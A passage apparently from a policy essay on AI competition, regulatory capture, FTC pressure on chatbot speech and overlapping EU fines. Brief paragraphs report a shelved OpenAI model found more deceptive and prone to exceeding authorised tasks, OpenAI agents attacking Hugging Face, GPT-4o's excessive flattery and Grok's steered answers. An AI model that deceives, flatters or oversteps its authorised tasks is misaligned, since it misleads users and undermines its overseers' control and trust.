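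The researchers also calculated what would happen if each company could only be always safe or always unsafe. Two safe companies earn 59 points each on average. If one switches to unsafe steps, it can expect 121.6 points if it avoids a disaster, so switching raises its expected score unless the chance of disaster is at least 51.5 per cent. Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, two outcomes are stable, one where both companies are safe and one where both are unsafe. The unsafe company bears the loss itself in this game, but in reality much of the harm would fall on other people, so a developer would need fines or liability to face the same incentive.

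### Whether customers reward safety

The opposing argument is that safety is part of a good product, so more competition produces more of it. A bank will not buy an assistant that leaks its clients' data, and a developer whose agent deletes files will soon lose customers. Customers who can choose among nine developers instead of four can more easily leave a careless one. CNIL cites research linking compliance with the GDPR to better security and greater consumer trust, and Johnson and colleagues found that the use of vendors offering privacy tools more than doubled.

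This works best when customers can see a defect and suffer from it themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. Some expert testers had felt beforehand that the model behaved slightly oddly, but users in trials seemed to like it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after public criticism. In August it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, but so many users complained that it quickly restored the old one for paying subscribers. GPT-4o was also the model in the Raine family's lawsuit over their son's death. Customers objected to an obvious fault in April, but in August many defended a product whose warmth may have harmed some of them.

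OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, reported by Reuters on 28 September, is better evidence for the optimists. The company had planned to release the model in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. No law had forced OpenAI to hold the model back, and its competitors were still selling theirs.

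A strict race to the bottom would not produce that decision, but customers may not have caused it either. OpenAI had faced intense scrutiny since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it could expect lawsuits and new legislation if another model misbehaved. Paying customers would also have noticed the faults, since businesses do not want agents that exceed their instructions. They would have much less reason to complain about a hidden ability to help with a biological weapon. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Felstead accepts that customer demand or fear of regulation may give developers some profit motive for safety, but thinks fierce competition can outweigh it. The shelved model is consistent with his view, since both pressures were unusually strong that month.

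### The charge of regulatory capture

If compliance costs can drive out competitors, large developers might ask for regulation to protect themselves. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, including to keep newcomers out. Sam Altman faced this accusation after he asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said that large companies were exaggerating the danger to avoid competing with open-source models. Altman replied that the rules should apply only above a high threshold of capability.

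In the entry model, a cost that falls equally on every firm brings the survivors no lasting profit, which gives some reason to doubt the simplest version of the charge that strict rules help incumbents. An incumbent does gain if it has already paid the cost or if the rule is harder for its rivals to meet. Developers have also not behaved as though strict rules would obviously help them. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's main AI safety bill, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

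Anthropic is now the company most often accused of seeking regulatory capture, because it supports regulation more openly than its competitors. When David Sacks made the accusation in October 2025, Amodei replied that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted smaller companies, and that harming start-ups made no sense for a company that sold to so many of them. This reply is fair for start-ups that buy Claude, but less convincing for a company that wants to train a rival to Claude, because it would have to outgrow the exemption to succeed.

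On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates criticised it as weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

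The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wants to burden competitors with compliance costs, since much of it would be cheap to obey. It better fits a different kind of capture, in which a company accepts a mild national law to escape stricter state ones. Anthropic can reasonably reply that a single national standard costs less to follow than fifty different ones, and this matters most to small companies with few lawyers. That argument supports a uniform standard but doesn't justify a weak one.

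Amodei's November proposals were stricter, and Sacks called them regulatory capture too. Mandatory testing and evaluators inside each company would add fixed costs for new frontier developers, though these would probably be small beside the cost of training. The proposed wait between much stronger models would mainly restrain the leader, so a company that wanted to lock in its lead would be unlikely to propose it unless it expected to be behind.

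The charge of regulatory capture is most convincing when a rule requires something that one type of competitor cannot do at any price. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor how everyone uses the model or withdraw it after finding a flaw. A duty to do either would exclude open-weight developers, including small ones that put pressure on the prices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The danger may sometimes justify excluding them, but legislators should then defend the restriction on open weights directly rather than treat it as an ordinary compliance cost.

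## Competition powers used to change what AI systems say

An official who enforces competition law may have other aims, such as influencing speech that the government cannot restrict directly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces both antitrust and consumer protection law. Since 2025 it has used those powers against what it regards as political bias, first at online platforms and advertising agencies and then at AI developers.

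### The inquiry into "tech censorship"

On 20 February 2025 the FTC asked the public about platforms that had banned users, hidden their posts or cut off their income because of their speech or affiliations. Kelley Drye's *FTC Takes Step to End “Tyranny of Big Tech” with RFI* notes that the questions also covered penalties for what users did outside the platform.

A month later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the FTC was not "the censorship police" but that censorship by a dominant platform could be an abuse of market power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC’s Ferguson Says Tech Censorship Practices May Violate Antitrust Law* (2025). A platform with few competitors can treat its users badly because they have nowhere else to go. His second theory was about agreements. Even before he became chairman, he wanted to prosecute collusion between platforms and confront advertiser boycotts,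 according to BCLP's *FTC Chair Requests Information on Big Tech “Censorship”* (2025).

Removing posts is poor evidence of market power, because platforms in competitive markets also remove posts that many users and advertisers dislike. The FTC's inquiry was only a request for information, which ICLE distinguishes from a law-enforcement investigation, and it has led to no known report or case against a platform. The FTC made much more progress against advertising agencies, where it could allege an agreement.

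### The orders against advertising agencies

Omnicom and Interpublic were the third- and fourth-largest buyers of advertising space in the United States when Omnicom agreed to acquire Interpublic for $13.5 billion. The FTC alleged that agencies had coordinated decisions not to advertise on certain websites, partly through industry associations, and that this could reduce publishers' revenue. A merger that left fewer large agencies would make such coordination easier.

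The FTC allowed the Omnicom/IPG merger on conditions. Its *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a ban on agreements with third parties that hinder advertising based on political or ideological viewpoints. Under the final order of September 2025, Omnicom may withhold advertising on those grounds only at a customer's "express and individualized direction" (FTC, 2025). The final order also covers viewpoints on "the veracity of news reporting", according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*.

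A ban on agreements suits a case about coordination, but the order also seems to cover choices Omnicom makes alone, such as offering every client a standard list of unreliable news sites. Omnicom had a large merger to complete and accepted the terms, so no court decided whether the FTC could have imposed them.

In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. They alleged that since 2018 the big agencies had used two trade associations to agree on a "Brand Safety Floor", a common standard that made sites with "misinformation" ineligible for advertising. The FTC says agencies normally compete by offering advertisers better or cheaper ways to avoid unsuitable sites, and that the common standard ended this competition. Proskauer puts the combined buying power of these agencies and their alleged co-conspirators at more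 than $81 billion.

The three agencies settled without admitting wrongdoing, UPI reported. Havas, the last of the six largest agencies, later accepted a similar order, and a federal court in Texas approved all the settlements. The FTC approved the complaints on Ferguson's vote alone. The other commissioner, Mark Meador, had recused himself, and President Trump had removed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

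X had already made its own boycott claim in 2024, when it sued the World Federation of Advertisers and companies including Mars and CVS Health, accusing them of boycotting it illegally. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit in March 2026 because X had not shown a harm under antitrust law, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). X complained only that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X", according to a passage quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), which represented one of the defendants.

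That ruling does not refute the FTC's theory, because the FTC alleged harm to advertisers and did not have to prove an injury of its own. But no one has yet contested the theory at trial. It matters to AI developers because the FTC could use it to challenge a joint standard on how chatbots handle election misinformation, arguing that developers should compete over how their models answer political questions.

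### The Media Matters litigation

Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors conservative media, reported in November 2023 that advertisements on X had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. Several large advertisers then left the platform. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations into Media Matters, and federal courts blocked both investigations because they were likely retaliation for its speech.

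The FTC sent Media Matters its own demand in May 2025, as part of its investigation of advertising boycotts. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the demand covered the group's studies of social media advertising, the data and code needed to replicate them, its budgets, and its communications about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation. The competition theory was that Media Matters might have helped advertisers coordinate. But according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the appeals judges noted that the demand did not identify any law the group might have broken.

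A federal judge blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that the FTC had probably acted with "retaliatory animus", as quoted by Media Matters. The appeals court refused to suspend that ruling in October and heard the FTC's appeal on 13 April 2026. Three days later the FTC withdrew the demand. According to MLex's *US FTC moves to voluntarily dismiss appeal in Media Matters suit* (2026), the FTC said its settlement with the three agencies had made the information unnecessary. The two sides settled on 4 May, and the court dismissed the appeal.

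The FTC also withdrew its demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which rate the reliability of news sites, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). Settlements plausibly explain the withdrawal, since an agency needs less evidence once its targets have settled. But withdrawing also let the FTC avoid an appeals court ruling on its motives.

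### Pressure on AI developers

Congress asked AI developers about censorship before the FTC did. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation, to learn whether officials had "coerced or colluded with" them (Benton Institute, *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*).

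That July, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta on how they select and censor inputs. He also demanded that they explain why three of their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". Bailey argued that companies that advertise neutral chatbots might be deceiving consumers under the state's Merchandising Practices Act (Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*). Missouri does not seem to have sued.

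Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that Jordan and Bailey made opposite complaints. Jordan objected to government pressure on what models say, while Bailey applied such pressure because he disliked an answer. Bailey's legal theory is also weak on these facts, because a ranking of presidents is an opinion, which a court cannot easily call a false statement about a product.

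The federal government can also influence what AI systems say through what it buys. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because a model doesn't meet these terms, the developer has to pay to take it out of use.

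The order formally covers only what the government buys, but a developer that trains one main model for all its customers may find it cheaper to change that model than to maintain a second. Senator Ed Markey called the order "patently unconstitutional" and urged AI companies to fight it. He also cited a statement by Grok that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right". A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, but the example shows that officials of either party could accuse a developer of political bias.

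| Action | Power used | What officials wanted | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC orders against six advertising agencies | Competition law | No joint standards based on political viewpoint | Yes |
| House letters to 16 AI companies, March 2025 | Congressional oversight | Records of contacts with the Biden administration | No |
| Missouri's demands, July 2025 | State consumer protection law | Training records and an explanation of Trump's ranking | A threat of legal action |
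| Order on "woke AI", July 2025 | Government procurement | Neutral models | For government suppliers |
| FTC letter to Apple, February 2026 | Consumer protection law | A review of how Apple News selects articles | No |
| FTC statement on AI accuracy, July 2026 | Consumer protection law | Disclosure of hidden aims | Only a proposal |

None of the actions against AI developers is based on competition law, although the FTC is a competition authority and Ferguson began with a competition theory. Consumer protection law is easier to use because the FTC does not have to define a market or show dominance or an agreement. In his letter to Apple, Ferguson again denied being the "speech police" but said he could act against material misrepresentations and omissions, according to the Associated Press' *Trump’s FTC chief says he’s not the ‘speech police’* (2026). Five months later, the FTC proposed applying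 much the same theory to chatbots.

### The FTC's proposal on AI accuracy

A December 2025 executive order told the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026. It argues that consumers expect objective answers because companies market their models as helpful and accurate. A company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological aim may therefore be deceiving its customers, even if it was trying to obey a state law.

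The main target was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, which the state has since revised. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the FTC believes training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could count as deception. A company could avoid liability by disclosing such training. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the disclosure would have to be more prominent the further the model departs from what users expect. The firm adds that a policy statement creates no new legal duties by itself.

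The theory works well in a narrow case. If a developer advertised a chatbot that never takes political sides but secretly instructed it to favour one party, the FTC could bring an ordinary false-advertising case. A general claim that a chatbot is helpful is much harder to read as a promise of political neutrality. Keith Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argues that many answers are subjective and are not business practices. He also thinks the FTC would need a full rulemaking procedure, not just a policy statement, to override state law.

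The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was more sympathetic. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) accepts that the integrity of AI answers is a consumer protection issue, because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical decisions. But CyberScoop, which reviewed dozens of critical comments, found that even the FTC's ideological allies feared political censorship of AI outputs. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version of the policy statement by early December 2026.

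An even-handed policy would also apply to Grok, whose behaviour in May 2025 was a clearer case of undisclosed steering than an unflattering ranking of presidents. It began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

### Three Supreme Court cases

The Supreme Court decided three cases in 2024 that limit what officials can do about private speech. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns, and had told one insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Court unanimously held that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment, because officials may not coerce a private company in order to suppress someone else's speech.

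Judges decide whether a demand is coercive by looking at its wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, any mention of adverse consequences, and whether the recipient took it as a threat. Bailey's letters meet several of these criteria, because he could sue the companies and said they might have broken the law. Companies would find even a polite request from the FTC's chairman hard to ignore, because the agency has power over mergers.

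*Murthy v. Missouri* makes such pressure difficult to challenge. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users alleged that Biden officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to the government. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating, and some had started before the officials contacted them.

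A user who thinks political pressure changed a chatbot's answers would face the same problem, because developers adjust their models constantly and for many reasons. A developer that received a threat could sue more easily, but it may choose not to if it needs government contracts or approval for a merger. Causation is easier to prove when an official takes credit. In April 2026 a court ruled against former Attorney General Pam Bondi over demands that Meta and Apple remove groups and apps, and Techdirt notes that she had boasted of the demands on Fox News.

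The third case, *Moody v. NetChoice*, concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The Court sent the cases back for more analysis, but the majority reasoned that a state may not interfere with a platform's choices just to create what the state considers a better balance of views. If that reasoning covers chatbots, the government cannot require a developer to make its model more conservative or more liberal.

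### What courts have said about AI output

Fentonmiller would apply *Moody* to AI, together with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which gave video games full First Amendment protection. Courts have been more cautious. Judge Conway declined at an early stage of the Character.AI case to hold that a chatbot's words are speech. A federal judge in California was more willing to protect people who use AI to express themselves, and in August 2025 he struck down a state law on deceptive AI-generated election content because it restricted too much political speech, including satire.

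These decisions leave room for a compromise that protects developers' deliberate choices about political answers without protecting every word a model generates. A company that writes rules on how its chatbot should discuss abortion is making an editorial choice much like a newspaper's. An unwanted bias that emerges from training data is harder to describe as an editorial choice. But an official who orders the company to correct that bias still has to decide what a neutral answer would be.

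False commercial advertising receives no First Amendment protection, so the FTC can still punish a company for lying about its product. The government also has more freedom as a buyer. Under *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), it can define what it pays for but cannot use funding to control a recipient's speech outside the programme. Requiring a neutral model in government offices is therefore easier to defend than requiring neutrality in everything a supplier sells.

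### Concentrated power over information

Supporters of the FTC's approach can point out that competition law has long applied to the press. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the news agency's members had barred it from selling news to non-members and could make it harder for their competitors to join. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect this arrangement. In *Turner Broadcasting* (1994), the Court applied a more lenient constitutional test to a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, because Congress had acted to protect competition rather than to favour a message.

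If a few assistants come to answer most people's questions, their owners will have more influence over public debate than any newspaper. Some legal systems openly allow authorities to consider such influence. British ministers can intervene in media mergers to protect plurality, and EU merger law lets member states do the same. It is reasonable to want several independent AI developers for the same reason as several independent newspapers.

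That is a good argument for access orders, merger control and action against boycotts that actually restrict competition. It is a much weaker argument for complaints about particular answers. Bailey wrote to companies that compete with each other, and anyone who dislikes their politics can use Grok. More competition would also produce chatbots that give more varied answers, whereas an official standard of neutrality would make them more alike.

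Critics argue that an investigation can suppress speech even if no penalty follows. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* warned that continued investigation would "chill speech and journalism" and called the case part of a wider pattern. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. Advertisers who avoid a site on principle can rely on that case, but agencies that coordinate for commercial reasons have a weaker claim to its protection.

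AI developers have paid more attention to political bias since the pressure began. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that, on its own test, its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less political bias than their predecessors. Anthropic published a test of even-handedness the following month. Both companies had commercial reasons to please users across the political spectrum, and a more balanced chatbot may well be a better one. But critics worry that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer changed an answer because it was unfair or because it annoyed an official.

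### The dispute between Washington and Brussels

American officials have also used these powers against foreign content rules. In August 2025 Ferguson warned more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, about obeying the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and Britain's Online Safety Act. He wrote that a company could be breaking the FTC Act if it censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy a foreign government.

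Jordan turned to AI developers in November, when he subpoenaed OpenAI about its contacts with foreign governments. He argued that such policies are "generally global in scope", according to Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). In March 2026 he reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that his subpoenas still applied. By then the companies had handed over thousands of documents, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

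The administration added trade and immigration measures. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named the French AI developer Mistral among possible targets. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing platforms to censor Americans. They included Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who championed the DSA, and the head of the Global Disinformation Index.

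The European Commission condemned the visa bans and said the EU has a sovereign right to regulate business in its territory. It also denies that the DSA is a censorship law, and when it fined X that month, it stressed that the case concerned transparency. The denial is convincing for the rules on ad repositories and researchers' access to data, but less complete for the duty to reduce systemic risks, which can give a company reason to restrict lawful material.

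For an AI developer, the conflict depends partly on how it complies. It can add a filter that affects only European users, but if it retrains its model to meet a European duty, users everywhere may get different answers. Ferguson could call that censorship on behalf of a foreign power, and under the FTC's proposed statement it might also count as deceptive steering. Clear disclosure would answer the charge of deception, so a company could probably obey both sets of rules, though it would still face political trouble.

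American pressure has had some effect on how European officials work. Prabhat Agarwal, who heads the Commission's DSA enforcement team, reportedly told other regulators that colleagues had switched from email to an encrypted app with disappearing messages. The press also reported in September 2025 that the EU's trade commissioner had briefly held up an antitrust fine against Google during tariff talks. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

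There is little evidence that the pressure has stopped enforcement against AI services. Since the visa bans, the Commission has opened the Grok case, ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp and designated ChatGPT under the DSA. The designation came later than planned, but that may be because chatbots are hard to classify. The Grok case was still undecided after ten months, which is not unusual, since the Commission took two years to fine X in its earlier case.

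## When both laws apply: which authority decides and how penalties add up

A single product launch by an AI company can break several laws that different authorities enforce. If a company builds an assistant into a popular app, a competition authority may see an attempt to exclude rivals, a privacy regulator may object to the use of people's messages, and the European Commission may ask whether the company assessed the risk to children. EU law mostly allows these cases to proceed at the same time. In the United States, a regulatory law can prevent antitrust law from applying.

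### A privacy breach as part of a competition case

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from combining people's Facebook data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites unless users freely agreed. It argued that Facebook dominated social networking and imposed unfair terms, and it judged fairness by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

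In *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a competition authority may find that a dominant company's terms breach the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse. According to Ropes & Gray's *Competition authorities may assess GDPR compliance in abuse of dominance cases*, the Court reasoned that digital companies increasingly compete over personal data, so ignoring data protection rules would make competition law less effective.

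The competition authority must cooperate with the privacy regulators, however:

- If a regulator has already ruled on the same or similar terms, the authority must accept that ruling on the GDPR, but it can draw its own conclusions about competition.
- If the ruling is unclear or the regulator is still investigating, the authority must consult the regulator and may have to wait.
- If no regulator has acted, the authority must still consult. It can continue if the regulator does not object or does not reply within a reasonable time.

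The Bundeskartellamt closed the case in October 2024, after Meta gave users more control over their data. By then the Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricted the same practice directly. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA for making users either consent to having their data combined or pay for a subscription. Competition authorities now need the GDPR less in cases against gatekeepers, but they could still use it against a dominant AI developer that is not a gatekeeper.

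The judgment also makes dominance relevant to privacy law. A dominant company can obtain valid consent, but its dominance is "an important factor" in whether users consented freely, and the company must prove that they did. A developer that came to dominate the market for AI assistants would therefore find it harder to rely on consent to train on users' conversations.

### Using a breach of the DSA or the AI Act

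The Court considered only the GDPR, but it wrote more generally that a competition authority may need to examine compliance with "rules other than those relating to competition law". Ban (2026), in *Regulation as an input in abuse analysis under Article 102 TFEU*, considers this wording broad enough to cover the EU's newer digital laws. A breach of the Digital Services Act (DSA) or the AI Act could then be what the Court called a "vital clue" that a company was not competing normally.

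Even when a breach of another law suggests an abuse of dominance, Ban argues that the authority still needs a theory of how the conduct harms competition. She quotes the law professor Niamh Dunne, who asks whether a courier company abuses its dominance if it beats its rivals by making drivers break the speed limit. A developer that skips a risk assessment gains a similar advantage, because it saves money and launches sooner. If that advantage were enough, almost any legal breach by a dominant company could count as an abuse.

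The argument is stronger when the breach itself keeps users away from rivals. Suppose a dominant social network uses a misleading menu to stop people from choosing another company's assistant. The menu may break the DSA's ban on deceptive design, and it also excludes competitors. The AI Act could matter in a dispute like the one over Google's AI Overviews. If a developer failed to publish the required summary of its training data, publishers would find it harder to learn whether it had used their articles and to negotiate payment.

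Neither law sets out a full procedure for such cases. Ban notes that the AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to pass on information relevant to competition law, while the DSA only allows its board of national regulators to cooperate with competition bodies. The duty to consult probably applies anyway, because the Court derived it from a general principle of EU law. A national competition authority that suspected OpenAI of neglecting its systemic-risk duties would have to consult the Commission, which alone enforces those duties.

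Regulation can also make an access case easier. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), telecoms rules already required the company to share its local network with rivals, so the Commission did not have to prove that access was indispensable. The developer of a rival assistant could make the same argument about Android features that the DMA requires Google to open. Ban warns against applying the ruling automatically, since the lawmakers who created a duty may have weighed interests other than those that matter under Article 102.

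### Which authority takes the case

Several competition authorities can also investigate the same conduct. When the Commission opened its WhatsApp case in December 2025, it left out Italy, whose authority was already considering interim measures. Setari and Siragusa report in *Competition Stories* that a member of the Italian authority said it would be "very happy" to close its own case if the Commission took over.

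Meta could not have insisted on a single investigation. A national authority loses its power to act only when the Commission's case covers the same company, conduct, product, territory and dates. Amazon challenged a similar exclusion of Italy and lost in both EU courts. An Italian court also said that companies have no right to a "one-stop shop".

Setari and Siragusa, lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, would prefer the Commission to take more of these cases, because digital companies usually apply the same practices across Europe. They cite an investigation of Google's advertising technology that Italy closed in 2021 after the Commission opened its own. Their approach would make enforcement more consistent, but Italy acted against Meta well before the Commission did, and small assistants that depended on WhatsApp might not have survived a longer wait.

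The Commission can choose which law to apply when a gatekeeper's conduct falls under both the DMA and Article 102. Ban expects it to prefer the DMA, which is simpler to enforce and does not let the company defend itself by showing efficiencies. The Commission cannot use the DMA if the conduct is not covered by one of the obligations the law lists. Steptoe notes that even interim measures under the DMA require an apparent breach of one of these obligations.

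### When a company can be fined twice

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence in criminal proceedings. Large administrative fines can count as criminal for this purpose. In two judgments on 22 March 2022, the EU's Court of Justice explained how the rule applies to competition law.

The first concerned bpost, Belgium's main postal company, which introduced a new discount system in 2010. The postal regulator fined it €2.3 million in July 2011 for discriminating between customers. In December 2012 the competition authority, after taking the first fine into account, fined it another €37.4 million for abusing its dominance through the same discounts. A court later annulled the first fine because the discounts were not discriminatory. Bpost argued that it could not be punished for conduct it had been acquitted of.

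Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *bpost SA v Autorité belge de la concurrence* (2022), the ban on double punishment applies if the first decision is final and both cases concern identical facts, not merely similar ones. The Court dropped an earlier requirement in competition cases that both laws protect the same interest, which had made the ban easy to avoid.

A second fine on identical facts can still be lawful if it meets these conditions:

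- The two laws pursue different legitimate aims.
- Clear rules let the company predict that both laws may apply and that the authorities will coordinate.
- The authorities do coordinate, and they act close together in time.
- The penalties together are proportionate to the seriousness of the offences.

The Court left the final assessment to the Belgian judges but indicated that two decisions almost 17 months apart could be close enough.

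The second judgment, *Nordzucker*, concerned two authorities enforcing the same law in different countries. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022), representatives of two German sugar producers discussed the Austrian market by telephone. Germany's authority mentioned the call in a decision that fined one of the producers, Südzucker, €195.5 million. The Court held that Austria could also fine Südzucker unless the German decision had already covered the effects in Austria. By the same logic, Italy and the Commission could both fine Meta over WhatsApp if neither counted the effects in the other's territory.

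### A default assistant in a messaging app

Suppose a company that dominates messaging makes its own assistant the default in its messaging app, shuts out rival assistants and never assesses the risk to minors. If the app is subject to the DSA's strictest duties, the Commission could bring one case under Article 102 and another under the DSA.

The company might argue that both cases concern a single act, the update that added the assistant. The Commission would have a good answer, because the company could have excluded its rivals without skipping the risk assessment, or vice versa. The facts are therefore related but probably not identical. Even if a court found them identical, the Commission could probably justify two fines, since the laws have different aims and it enforces both.

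If the company is a gatekeeper and also gives the assistant data from people's messages without valid consent, that one act could breach both the DMA and the GDPR. The facts in the two cases may well be identical, so the second authority to act would have to meet the *bpost* conditions.

The table applies the maximum fines to a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the figure used for the comparison of fines at the start.

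| Conduct | Law | Maximum | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting out rival assistants | Article 102 | 10% | €1 billion |
| Not assessing the risk to minors | DSA | 6% | €600 million |
| Combining data without consent | DMA, first breach | 10% | €1 billion |
| Combining data without consent | GDPR | 4% | €400 million |
| **Total** | | **30%** | **€3 billion** |

Without the data breach, the maximum would be €1.6 billion. Actual fines would probably be much lower, partly because the Commission normally bases an Article 102 fine on the sales the conduct affected. If those sales were €300 million a year and the abuse lasted two years, a 10 per cent rate would give a starting point of €60 million. A free assistant may have even lower sales. A company can also avoid a fine by promising to change its conduct, as Microsoft did in 2025 over bundling its Teams software.

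But low sales do not guarantee a low fine. In March 2024 the Commission fined Apple €1.84 billion under Article 102 for stopping music-streaming services from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. Nearly all of that was a lump sum to deter Apple and other large companies. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple another €500 million under the DMA for similar restrictions across the App Store. Together the fines came to €2.34 billion, less than 1 per cent of Apple's annual turnover.

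Schrepel and de Boiscuillé (2026), in *Questioning the Digital Markets Act's Legality*, cite the Apple cases as evidence that the Commission uses the DMA and Article 102 interchangeably. They do not claim that the Commission punished Apple twice for the same offence, because the decisions covered different apps and periods. But their evidence could help a company whose two cases did cover identical facts, because the *bpost* conditions require the two laws to have different aims. That is harder to show for two laws about market power than for a competition law and a law about harmful content.

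The Charter protects companies only against a second punishment within the EU. Britain could fine the same company for the same launch under its own competition and online safety laws.

### The High-Level Group's paper on AI

The DMA created a High-Level Group of regulators to advise the Commission on applying the Act consistently with other laws. On 12 December 2025 the group endorsed a paper on AI, according to the European Commission's *Fifth meeting of the Digital Markets Act High-Level Group* (2025).

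The DMA High-Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* lists several overlaps. Competition law and the DMA can both apply when a gatekeeper adds AI to an existing service. The GDPR, the DMA and the Data Act all help users move their data to another provider. Five laws, including the DSA and the AI Act, address manipulative design. The DMA's aim of making gatekeepers share more information is also in tension with the GDPR, which limits the use of personal data to what is necessary.

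The paper also finds that EU laws lack consistent terms and definitions for AI. ChatGPT, for example, is a search engine under the DSA but runs on what the AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model. According to the paper, regulators also still need to clarify how far the DMA covers AI services. An analysis on LexBlog points out that several authorities sometimes enforce the same law, which increases the risk of contradictory decisions.

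One published version of the group's recommendation proposes to "explore possible mechanisms" for cooperation, including in enforcement. Another version, from the DMA High-Level Group, uses the word "establish". Neither describes a mechanism or specifies who should decide when regulators disagree.

The group's membership is also a weakness. It includes competition, data protection, consumer, telecoms and media authorities, but regulators responsible for the DSA and the AI Act attend by invitation, according to the European Commission's *DMA High-Level Group* page. The Commission's *Sixth meeting of the Digital Markets Act High-Level Group* (2026) records that the members discussed AI enforcement and their working methods again in March 2026. They announced no new procedure.

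### Joint guidelines and the British forum

Cooperation on the DMA and the GDPR is more advanced. In October 2025 the Commission and the European Data Protection Board published draft joint guidelines on matters such as valid consent for combining data and the anonymisation of search data. The Commission expected to publish the final version by the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026). Guidelines cannot bind the courts, but a gatekeeper that follows them has a good defence if either authority later objects.

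In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office instead set up a standing forum in 2020, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The forum coordinates research and policy, and in 2024 it began a pilot service that gave companies informal advice on AI and digital products that fall under more than one regulator.

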